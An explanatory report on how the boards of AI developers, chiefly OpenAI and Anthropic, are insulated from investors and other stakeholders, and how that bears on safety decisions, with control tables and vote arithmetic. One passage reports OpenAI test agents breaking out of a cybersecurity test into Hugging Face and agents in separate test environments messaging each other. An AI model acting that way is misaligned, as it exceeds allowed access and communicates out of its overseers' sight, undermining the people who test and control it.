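# Board structure and how AI developers respond to stakeholder pressure on safety

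## Boards, managers and pressure over AI safety

A board of directors has legal authority over a corporation. At a company that develops advanced AI systems, that authority covers decisions with effects far outside the company, including how long to test a new model before release, which uses to forbid, and how much money, computing power and staff time to devote to making systems safe rather than more capable (its safety spending). Investors, employees, governments and members of the public often press for different decisions through votes, lawsuits, resignations, contracts and open letters. Some AI developers have boards that few of these groups can influence, and some are run by a hired executive instead of a founder. Whether such arrangements make a company less responsive to pressure over safety is a question in corporate governance, the study of who makes a company's decisions and who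 can block them.

### What a board does

Delaware law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, along with a large share of big American companies. Its central rule, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, places the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board. Shareholders do not run the company, and Open Casebook, an online library of law-school texts, describes any rights they have to oversee operations as weak.

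The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires senior executives, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, though some major transactions also need shareholders' consent. Management, made up of the chief executive and the other officers, runs the company from day to day and answers to the board. The chief executive often sits on the board too. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a board may learn about a new model's risks almost entirely from the people who want to release it. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says AI developers should have safety bodies that are outside the chief executive's direct control and report straight to the board.

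Shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share. By default, holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director at any time without giving a reason. The company's charter, its founding legal document, can weaken that power. It can stagger the directors' terms over three years, so that about a third of the seats come up for election at each annual meeting. A majority then needs two meetings to replace most of the board, and in the meantime it can remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause.

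Startups rely heavily on separate share classes. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, usually take preferred shares with extra rights and at least one board seat, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Together these firms often hold most of the votes. Through the board they can replace senior managers and approve or reject the budget, so the ordinary startup board is highly exposed to pressure from its investors.

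Founders who want to keep control use supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs only a little over one-eleventh of the company, about 9%, to outvote all the other holders combined. A listed company in which one holder or group can elect most of the directors is a controlled company, and it may skip some stock-exchange rules on board independence. According to Gill Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, the listing documents of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, give Elon Musk and other insiders shares with ten times the ordinary voting power, and the company planned to use the exemptions, which let it operate without an independent board or an independent compensation committee.

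A professional manager is a chief executive hired to run a company that he or she neither founded nor controls. The board can dismiss such a manager, whereas a founder with a majority of the votes can replace the board.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty means they may not put their own interests first or break the law to make a profit. The duty of care means they must inform themselves before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision made carefully and in good faith by directors without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly.

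A stakeholder is anyone affected by a company or able to affect it, including shareholders, staff, customers, governments and the public. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may weigh the interests of other stakeholders only so far as doing so benefits shareholders financially. Many other states have statutes that let directors consider employees or the local community, generally without requiring it. Even the Delaware rule leaves room for safety, because a board that delays a risky model can nearly always argue that a disaster would hurt the share price.

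OpenAI and Anthropic have a different legal form, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, ruled for the first time on the duties of such directors. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a financing that could increase two investors' stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved it. When directors of an ordinary company sell control, they must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that this cannot be the aim of public benefit directors,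 and it dismissed the suit. Cooley notes that the shareholders challenged only the directors' search for a better financial offer and did not allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other interests.

The public gains no matching right to sue. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the public benefit gives directors no duty to outsiders, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. For a listed company worth $500 billion, this lowers the minimum holding from $10 billion to $2 million. Listing therefore lets far more investors sue, though judges will still defer to the board. A user or neighbour injured by the company's product has to rely on other laws.

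### The claim

A board is insulated from a group, such as investors, staff, government or the public, if that group cannot easily replace, sue or overrule it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, uses a narrower test, defining accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace the people in charge. Replacement is probably the strongest of these powers, but the others need separate attention. For example, becoming a public benefit corporation weakens shareholders' ability to sue but does not change their voting rights.

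This section assesses the claim that insulated boards and professional managers make AI developers respond less to pressure over safety. A related, older argument in corporate law holds that shareholders push companies into short-sighted decisions, so a board shielded from them will serve the company better in the long run. Bebchuk (2013) examined that argument at length in *The Myth That Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value* and rejected it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, nonetheless traces the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic to a version of this argument, in which a board insulated from shareholders would make safer and more socially responsible decisions.

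Both sides of that older dispute accept that insulating a board makes it less responsive to *shareholders*. The claim about AI developers extends this to stakeholders in general, which needs separate evidence. The part of the claim about professional managers has even less support. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites extensive sociological research in which managers resist safety spending when it conflicts with profit, but this does not establish that hired managers resist more than founders do.

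Testing the claim requires measuring three things: the board's insulation, the pressure on the company, and the company's response. Insulation depends on who can replace, sue or overrule the board. An observer can record pressure as a series of pressure episodes, which are dated, documented demands that a company change a particular safety decision or its safety spending. The response is what the company then did. Responsiveness is the amount of change in conduct for a given amount of pressure, so looking at the response alone is misleading. A developer that adds two weeks of testing after a polite letter from twenty academics is more responsive than one that adds two weeks after half its engineers threaten to quit.

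Some responses to pressure also go unreported. According to *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations abandon AI systems, it is hard to find cases where stakeholders' involvement was decisive, because people publish less about systems that never appeared. A company that quietly drops a project after staff object may appear to have ignored them.

Even three good measurements of one company would settle little about whether developers with insulated boards respond less to pressure. If a developer with an insulated board ignores a petition, one with an ordinary board might have ignored it too. Testing the claim requires comparing companies under similar pressure, or one company before and after its board changed. Developers also differ in size, wealth and product, and regression, which estimates one factor's effect while holding others fixed, can only partly correct for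 those differences.

### Insulated from whom?

No board is insulated from everyone. Fried and Reiter distinguish "fully insulated" overseers, whom investors cannot remove, from "partly insulated" ones such as Anthropic's, whom a large majority of stockholders can remove. Both labels concern only investors, and a board well insulated from them may still be unable to resist pressure from another group.

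In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, which had no shareholders to vote it out, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter within days threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted him out were gone. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls groups with this sort of power "superstakeholders". They are employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in a company's future profits and also provide something it cannot do without, such as scarce skills or computing power.

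Brackwater, a hypothetical company, is an unlisted public benefit corporation with seven directors. A trust elects four of them, and the trustees choose their own successors. Investors elect two, and the founders and employees, who hold the common shares, elect one. Investors can remove their own two directors at any time, but not the trust's four. An investor with 1.5% of the stock cannot sue over how the board balances profit against the public benefit unless other shareholders join the suit. On paper, the board is well insulated from investors. But the company is still open to pressure from the cloud supplier that provides all its computing and from its 400 researchers, who could quickly find jobs at a rival.

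### Pressure in which direction?

Worried staff, campaigners and regulators may press AI developers for more safety, but developers also face plenty of pressure in the opposite direction. Investors may want an earlier release, and a government customer may want a restriction lifted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes competition as sharpening the trade-off between speed and safety, in a market where companies have weak incentives to prevent harms to third parties. Pressure from rivals is hard to record because rivals make no demands. It reaches a developer indirectly, when an investor or a manager points to a rival's latest release.

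Whether stakeholder pressure favors more or less caution on safety depends on what a group demands, not on which group it is. According to *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), Alphabet's shareholders have pressed for stronger board oversight of AI, arguing that weak oversight is a business risk. The OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter, by contrast, rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast for safety.

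Suppose the board of Brackwater, an AI developer, comes under pressure three times in a year. In March, 120 researchers ask for six more weeks of testing before a release, and the board refuses. In June, the two largest investors ask it to halve the testing team's computing budget because a rival has shipped first, and the board refuses. In October, the cloud supplier, which wants to resell the next model, hints that it may give its machines to other customers unless the model is out by the end of the month. The board releases the model with two weeks of tests still to do.

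If each refusal scores 0 and each concession 1, Brackwater's average is one-third. That average is nearly useless because responsiveness is not the same as safety. The March refusal meant six weeks less testing, the June refusal saved the testing budget, and the board's only concession made the product less safe. Low responsiveness can be good or bad, depending on what the company is resisting. A useful record would list the three scores separately, with who made each request and whether it was for more or less safety. It would also note that the researchers could have hurt the company but never threatened to.

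Fried and Reiter argue that overseers charged with protecting a mission may resist commercial pressure too much, harming both the mission and investors, as well as too little, which is the more common worry. A board that resists all outside pressure is therefore a safeguard only if its own judgment is sound.

The first step in judging real companies is to find out who can replace, sue or overrule the board, in practice as well as on paper, because this determines how insulated the board is. The second is to use theory and the record of other industries to state what to expect from each kind of board and manager. This has to happen before anyone looks at how AI developers behaved, because almost any behaviour can be made to fit a theory afterwards. The third is to measure pressure and response, using rules fixed in advance and applied equally to companies the observer admires and companies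 the observer distrusts. Companies can be compared only after these three steps.

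## How to read who controls the board at OpenAI and Anthropic

No single document determines who controls a board. A company's charter sets out which shares elect which directors, but an investor contract, a trust agreement or a settlement with a government can take away much of that voting power. The six questions below work for any company. Their order matters because a later answer can override an earlier one.

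1. Who appoints the directors? Count seats before votes. An investor with 90% of the ordinary votes has little control if a separate class of shares elects four directors out of seven.
2. Who can remove them, and on what grounds? Directors will listen to a group that can dismiss them without giving a reason. They can mostly ignore one that must first prove misconduct.
3. Who can veto a decision? Vetoes usually cover mergers, new shares and changes to the company's purpose. At an AI developer they may also cover the release of a model. A veto holder can stop the board but cannot make it act.
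4. What must directors weigh? It may be profit, a balance of interests or a single mission. The answer decides which arguments a director can properly use in the boardroom and which complaints a court will hear.
5. Who can change the rules? The first four answers last only until somebody amends them, so look for the easiest route to an amendment.
6. Who can sue? If nobody has the right to go to court over a duty, it depends on goodwill.

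Each answer should name people. "The Foundation" and "the Trust" are only names of organisations, and the reader still has to find out who sits on them and who chose those people. Clauses that begin "so long as" also matter because they can show how control could be lost. Suppose the trust at Brackwater, the hypothetical developer, elects four of the company's seven directors so long as it owns a special share, and its five trustees can sell the share by majority vote. Three trustees could then give up the trust's control of the board.

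### The two structures side by side

OpenAI consists of two organisations, each with its own board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The present terms date from October 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring after nearly a year of argument over an earlier plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, in closely matching form, in Delaware News (2025).

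Anthropic is a single company. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the business. The main source for the trust's current terms is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not listed its shares but may do so in 2027.

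| Question | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints directors? | The Foundation's board appoints all of them | The Trust elects a majority. A general vote fills the other seats, and seven co-founders have 50.1% of it |
| Who removes them? | The Foundation's board. Other stockholders have a limited right at most | The Trust removes the directors it elects. The general vote decides on the others |
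| Who can veto? | The Foundation, over six kinds of corporate change. Its Safety and Security Committee, over releases | The co-founders, over anything that needs a majority of the general vote |
| What must directors weigh? | Only the mission on safety and security, and a balance of interests on other matters | A balance of interests on every matter |
| Who can change the rules? | The Foundation must agree to any important change, and must warn California's attorney general of the largest ones | A very large majority of stockholders can change or end the Trust |
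| Who can sue? | The California attorney general, over the conditions. Stockholders with 2% of the shares, over the balance of interests | Stockholders with $2 million worth of shares, over the balance of interests |

### OpenAI since October 2025

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. It also has the power to remove them, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as "sole", so other stockholders could also have a right to remove directors. Any such right would be of limited use, because only the Foundation could appoint replacements.

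Six kinds of change need the Foundation's written approval: amendments to the company's governance guidelines, changes to its mission, a sale of the company or its main assets, new Class N shares, most new shares that carry a vote on directors, and charter amendments that would harm the Class N holder in particular. The Foundation has these rights as long as it keeps its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, and the Foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to one.

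On ordinary business, OpenAI Group's directors balance interests like the directors of any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The memorandum explicitly excludes stockholders' financial interests. A director therefore could not properly oppose two more weeks of testing on the ground that the delay would cost $400 million. But the director could argue that releasing a useful model sooner benefits humanity, and this argument will usually favour the same decision as the financial one.

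The rule's scope is also uncertain. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security". For example, the rule might or might not cover a price cut that gives ten times as many people access to a risky model.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest publicly documented formal safety power at either company. It belongs to the Foundation, so OpenAI Group's directors cannot abolish it. It can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all of that board's meetings.

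The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said the company had not pushed back. That could mean OpenAI accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asks only for what OpenAI will readily give. Outsiders cannot tell which, because nobody has published which models it delayed or for how long.

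Not For Private Gain lists several other reasons for doubt. It was written by advocates, but most of its points are easy to check. OpenAI has not published the approval contract, although the memorandum entitles the California attorney general to a copy. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

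The committee also depends on what the company tells it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As early as May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents from separate test environments messaging one another. Whether anyone told the committee is not public. The power to halt a release does little about a danger that arises during testing, before the committee has heard how the model is behaving.

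Control of OpenAI is also hard to read because the Foundation and OpenAI Group boards consist largely of the same people. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors: Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. All except Kolter were also directors of OpenAI Group. In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

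Under the conditions of October 2025, OpenAI had one year to find a second director, besides the committee's chair, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the now standard method of training models on human feedback, joined that board and the committee on 9 September 2026 (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He attends OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer, according to the Italian news report *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). This arrangement appears to meet the condition several weeks before the deadline.

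If nobody has left since June, the Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the OpenAI Group board that they are meant to supervise. Removing the whole Group board would take six votes, so Kolter and Christiano, the two who are not Group directors, would need at least four colleagues to vote for their own removal. The Foundation's power to replace directors therefore protects well against investors but does little to check the directors themselves. Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with that view is easily outvoted on a board of 11 but has more influence on a small committee that can stop a release.

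The attorneys general have more formal power over OpenAI than any other outsiders. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. The attorney general can hire experts to review a major transaction at the Foundation's expense, and can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. The 21-day notice gives the attorney general a warning but no veto, so an attorney general who objected would still have to persuade a judge.

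These conditions could loosen. Fortune's (2026) report on Fried and Reiter's work included a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made a public offering difficult. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission.

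### Anthropic since its listing

Anthropic gave the Trust its power in stages. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, the Trust's special Class T shares let it elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The Trust can now elect and remove a majority of the authorised board.

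Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the trustees choose their successors, they fit Fried and Reiter's term "mission guardian", a self-appointed overseer who can put a company's mission above its investors' profit. OpenAI's Foundation is the other leading example.

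The Trust has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). It also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. To remove him, the trustees would need directors willing to do it, and would have to replace any of their own directors who refused.

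The right to fill most of a board's seats does not guarantee a majority, because seats can be empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes each seat as of early October, before the listing. The Trust had four of the seven seats. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, held three of them, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who represented the preferred shareholders, held the three seats outside the Trust's control.

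The sitting directors therefore split three to three, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For several months the Trust did not have a working majority, though the trustees could have gained one at any time by filling the empty seat.

Since Anthropic's listing, stockholders have filled the board seats outside the Trust's control by a general vote. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, and it belongs to the Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, reports that a majority of the seven directs the LLC, so four people can decide any general vote. The seven own only about 10% of the business, according to The Paypers, but selling more ordinary shares does not reduce their 50.1% of the vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority,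 their votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, one of the few cases in which outside investors could decide the outcome.

At Anthropic, the Trust and the founders can together elect every director, and other shareholders have less control. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no general vote (and are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N). Employees receive Class E shares, which count only on limited matters. Only one of the five classes is for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

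Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and can skip the requirement for an independent nominating committee, which proposes candidates for board seats. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, so a senior manager helps choose the people who oversee management. OpenAI gave up this option, since its conditions require a nominating committee made up only of independent directors.

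Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both joined the board through the Trust, although loops inferred this by elimination in Liddell's case. Unlike OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's belongs to the company's own board and so answers to colleagues who include the chief executive and the president, and its members have the ordinary duty of a public benefit director, which lets them consider what a delay would cost stockholders. They may still decide to delay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure exists to balance profit against the public benefit, and it has told investors that this could mean abandoning profitable opportunities.

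Once most of the co-founders have gone and Class F, the founders' share, has lapsed, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms. Public shareholders will then control the general vote for the first time, but on a board of seven with four Trust seats, they might fill only one seat a year and would still have a minority after three years. The staggered terms therefore slow investors down, but the Trust's majority would keep them from taking over even without those terms.

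### The stockholder override

A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change or end the Trust even if the trustees object. Press reports put the threshold at 85% of votes. Fried and Reiter call this override a "kill switch" and consider it one reason Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's, since they worry that guardians can do too much as well as too little.

Stockholders' power to override the Trust probably comes from the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October, rather than from the charter. loops found nothing in Anthropic's September 2026 charter that lets other stockholders overrule the Trust, and converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one needs the Trust's consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version of the charter, also concluded that Anthropic cannot disempower the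 Trust while the Class T stock exists.

In the prospectus's opening description, the founders' 50.1% applies to "matters submitted to stockholders generally". It is unclear from that description whether those matters include a vote to end the Trust. An agreement written before the founders' share existed might count only ordinary shares, or Anthropic might have updated it.

If the founders' special votes count, they make up 50.1% of the total, and Class A shares make up the other 49.9%. The 85% majority needed to end the Trust is then impossible without the founders. With their special votes, it takes another 34.9% of the total, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The founders also own Class A shares, and their holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion. Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading, about $1.3 trillion at $97 a share,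 implies some 13.4 billion shares outstanding, which would give the founders roughly 13% of them. (The Paypers' lower figure of 10% probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.) The founders would then need about two-thirds of the remaining votes to end the Trust.

If only Class A shares count, the founders' 13% is just short of the 15% needed to block an override alone. Investors who wanted to end the Trust against the founders' wishes would still need about 97% of all the other votes, which is practically impossible at a company with so many small shareholders. The founders may well have a blocking stake, because the 13.4 billion shares probably include the partners' non-voting shares. If there are more than about 2 billion of those, the founders hold over 15% of the voting shares. With 13%, founders who wanted to end the Trust would need about 83% of the other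 holders' votes. These figures are rough because the founders' holdings include some stock options, which carry no votes until the founders exercise them.

| | Founders' special votes count | Only Class A shares count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can investors end the Trust if all the founders object? | No | Only with about 97% of the other votes, and perhaps not at all |
| How much outside support do the founders need to end it? | About two-thirds | About 83% |

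Low turnout makes both harder if the threshold is a share of all outstanding votes, not just votes cast, because an absent shareholder then counts as a no. If a quarter of outside votes were missing, the founders in the first case would need almost nine in ten of the rest.

The kill switch is now a weak tool for investors and a somewhat stronger one for the founders. Fried and Reiter described Anthropic's Trust as "partly insulated" from investors before the founders' share became public. Since the listing, investors acting alone can do little to the Trust. A dispute with management is the more realistic danger. Suppose the trustees decided that Dario Amodei should be dismissed, and replaced two reluctant directors to get enough votes. The founders could not stop the dismissal through the general vote, because they do not elect those directors. They could ask investors to join them in ending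 the Trust, and if their special votes count, they would start with 50.1 of the 85 percent they need. Trustees who know this might never start the dispute, and outsiders would see no sign that they had held back.

### Who can still reach each board

OpenAI's board is well insulated from investors. They do not choose its directors, and the board cannot legally consider their financial interests when it makes decisions on safety and security. A stockholder would need 2% of the shares to sue over how directors balance interests on other matters. That stake would be worth $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI reportedly sought in its latest funding round. Employees and the public have no vote. The board is exposed to pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and indirectly from the voters who elect them. It is also exposed to pressure from its own chief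 executive and the other directors who serve on both boards, since the Foundation has few people of its own to contradict them.

Anthropic's share classes insulate its board from public investors and strategic partners, and the narrow scope of Class E insulates it from most employees. The majority of directors answer to the trustees and the minority to the founders. Management is better represented in the formal structure than at OpenAI, because two of the seven co-founders sit on the board and all seven vote on the Class F share. The listing did make it easier to sue over how the directors balance interests, because it lowered the required stake to $2 million, or about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price.

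No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one with OpenAI. An outsider who thinks OpenAI has neglected its safety conditions can write to an elected official with the power to take it to court. To press the same complaint about Anthropic, they would have to persuade a trustee, or find shareholders willing to sue and then convince a judge, who will normally defer to the board.

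## How to weigh shareholder pressure at founder-controlled and widely held companies

It is easier to tell who controls Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft than who controls OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the first four has a foundation or trust above its board, so the power to appoint and remove directors depends mostly on who holds the shareholder votes.

### Who holds the votes

Meta's publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg holds 99.8% of Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes, so he can elect or remove every director alone. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an appeal on an investor network's website, estimates his economic stake at only about 13%.

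All 12 of Meta's directors stand for election every year, and all of them won in May 2026. If Zuckerberg backed the whole slate, the counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) imply that about 55% of the other votes went against John Elkann, chief executive of the investment company Exor. Meta's compensation committee consists entirely of independent directors, but they all need Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board.

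Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes. Larry Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Together they hold 52.7%, enough to replace the whole board. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. Alphabet pays its staff in non-voting shares, so even very large stock awards don't dilute the founders' control.

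Elon Musk controls the board of SpaceX, which owns xAI, in two ways. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft of its prospectus, holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the directors, and Musk holds most of Class B. All shareholders elect the remaining directors, and Musk also has most of the combined vote. If he fell below half of the combined vote, he would still elect most of the board through his Class B shares.

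Musk is also unlikely to lose control of SpaceX's Class B shares. Only he, his family and certain entities can receive new ones, and any that are sold convert to ordinary Class A shares, according to The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026). Before the listing, he held 83.8% of the votes with 42.5% of the equity, according to Particle News.

SpaceX's investors have little prospect of suing either, because the bylaws send their claims to private arbitration and bar class actions. In May 2026, three large public pension investors in New York and California objected to these terms and to restrictions on removing Musk, The Texas Lawbook reports. In a June 2026 letter, the Council of Institutional Investors warned that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in the company's governance (CII, 2026). These limits apply to any investor who objects to xAI's safety decisions.

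Microsoft has one class of common stock with one vote per share, and nobody holds a controlling stake. Its directors stand for election every year and need a majority of the votes cast, so ordinary shareholders could replace the entire board at a single meeting. They have shown no wish to do so, as even the least popular of the 12 nominees won 91.5% of the vote at the December 2025 meeting (Microsoft, 2025).

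### What a shareholder proposal can do

Shareholders who cannot replace a board can still make public requests of it. A shareholder proposal is a short resolution, typically asking for a report or a policy, on which all shareholders vote at the annual meeting. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, a qualifying shareholder can require the company to print the proposal in its proxy statement. This spares the shareholder the cost of sending separate materials to other shareholders, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. To qualify, a shareholder needs to have held only $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one.

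Shareholder proposals are "almost always nonbinding", according to CII's *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026). A resolution that ordered managers to act could be improper under state law because the board is in charge, so proponents word theirs as requests. A board may lawfully ignore a proposal that wins 90% of the vote. Doing so is risky only if the same shareholders can vote the directors out, which is a risk at Microsoft but not at Meta.

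Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot, but the SEC has withdrawn from this role in stages. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests for the season running to 30 September 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). A company could still get a "no objection" letter by declaring without qualification that it had grounds to exclude the proposal, and the staff would not check its reasoning (Mondaq). Before the 2027 season the staff stopped reviewing exclusions altogether (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*).

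On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to rescind the rule itself. Its main stated reason was that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law (SEC 2026). In July, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had complained that a single person was behind about 41% of the proposals that reached a vote in the 2025–26 season (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*). The SEC allowed 60 days for comment, and the rule stays in force until the agency adopts a final version of the proposal.

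Without the rule, state law and each company's own documents would decide whose proposals get onto the ballot. If neither gave a proponent access to the ballot, the proponent could still raise a proposal at the meeting but would have to pay to canvass other shareholders. The SEC also wants to abolish the notices in which proponents argue their case to other investors. These notices are among the few published sources of estimates of how shareholders other than a company's founder voted.

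Texas shows what state rules might look like. SpaceX moved its incorporation there in 2024 and relies on newer Texas rules that require a proposal to come from holders with at least $1 million of stock or a 3% stake, according to Particle News. The $1 million minimum is 500 times the lowest federal threshold. It would shut out individual activists and small religious orders acting alone, but some campaigns could still meet it. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, reports that 56 Microsoft shareholders with more than $300 million between them filed a proposal on human rights for the 2026 meeting. Their average holding is above $5 million, so at least one of them must have more than $1 million.

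A company can also promise to keep the old system. Microsoft agreed in September 2026 to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The promise was part of a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group that has filed similar proposals at Procter & Gamble and Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Vote tables don't include settlements like this one.

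### Counting the other shareholders

Suppose a founder casts a fraction *f* of the votes and opposes a proposal. All of its support must come from the other shareholders, who cast 1 − *f*. If a fraction *s* of them vote yes, total support is *T* = *s*(1 − *f*), and therefore

*s* = *T* / (1 − *f*).

With *f* at 60% and *T* at 16%, *s* is 40%, so a proposal that appears to have lost badly had substantial support among the other shareholders. *T* can never exceed 1 − *f*. If Musk cast 80% of the votes at SpaceX against a proposal, it would get 20% even if every other shareholder supported it.

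The founder's share of votes cast is the right figure for estimating a proposal's support among other shareholders. The most common mistake is to use the founder's share of all votes outstanding, which is lower because many small shareholders don't vote and brokers can't vote on these proposals for clients who give no instructions. Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of Meta's votes but cast about 69% of those counted in May 2026. A proposal that received 10.2% of the votes counted therefore had 33% support among other shareholders. Using 60.8% would put that support at 26%.

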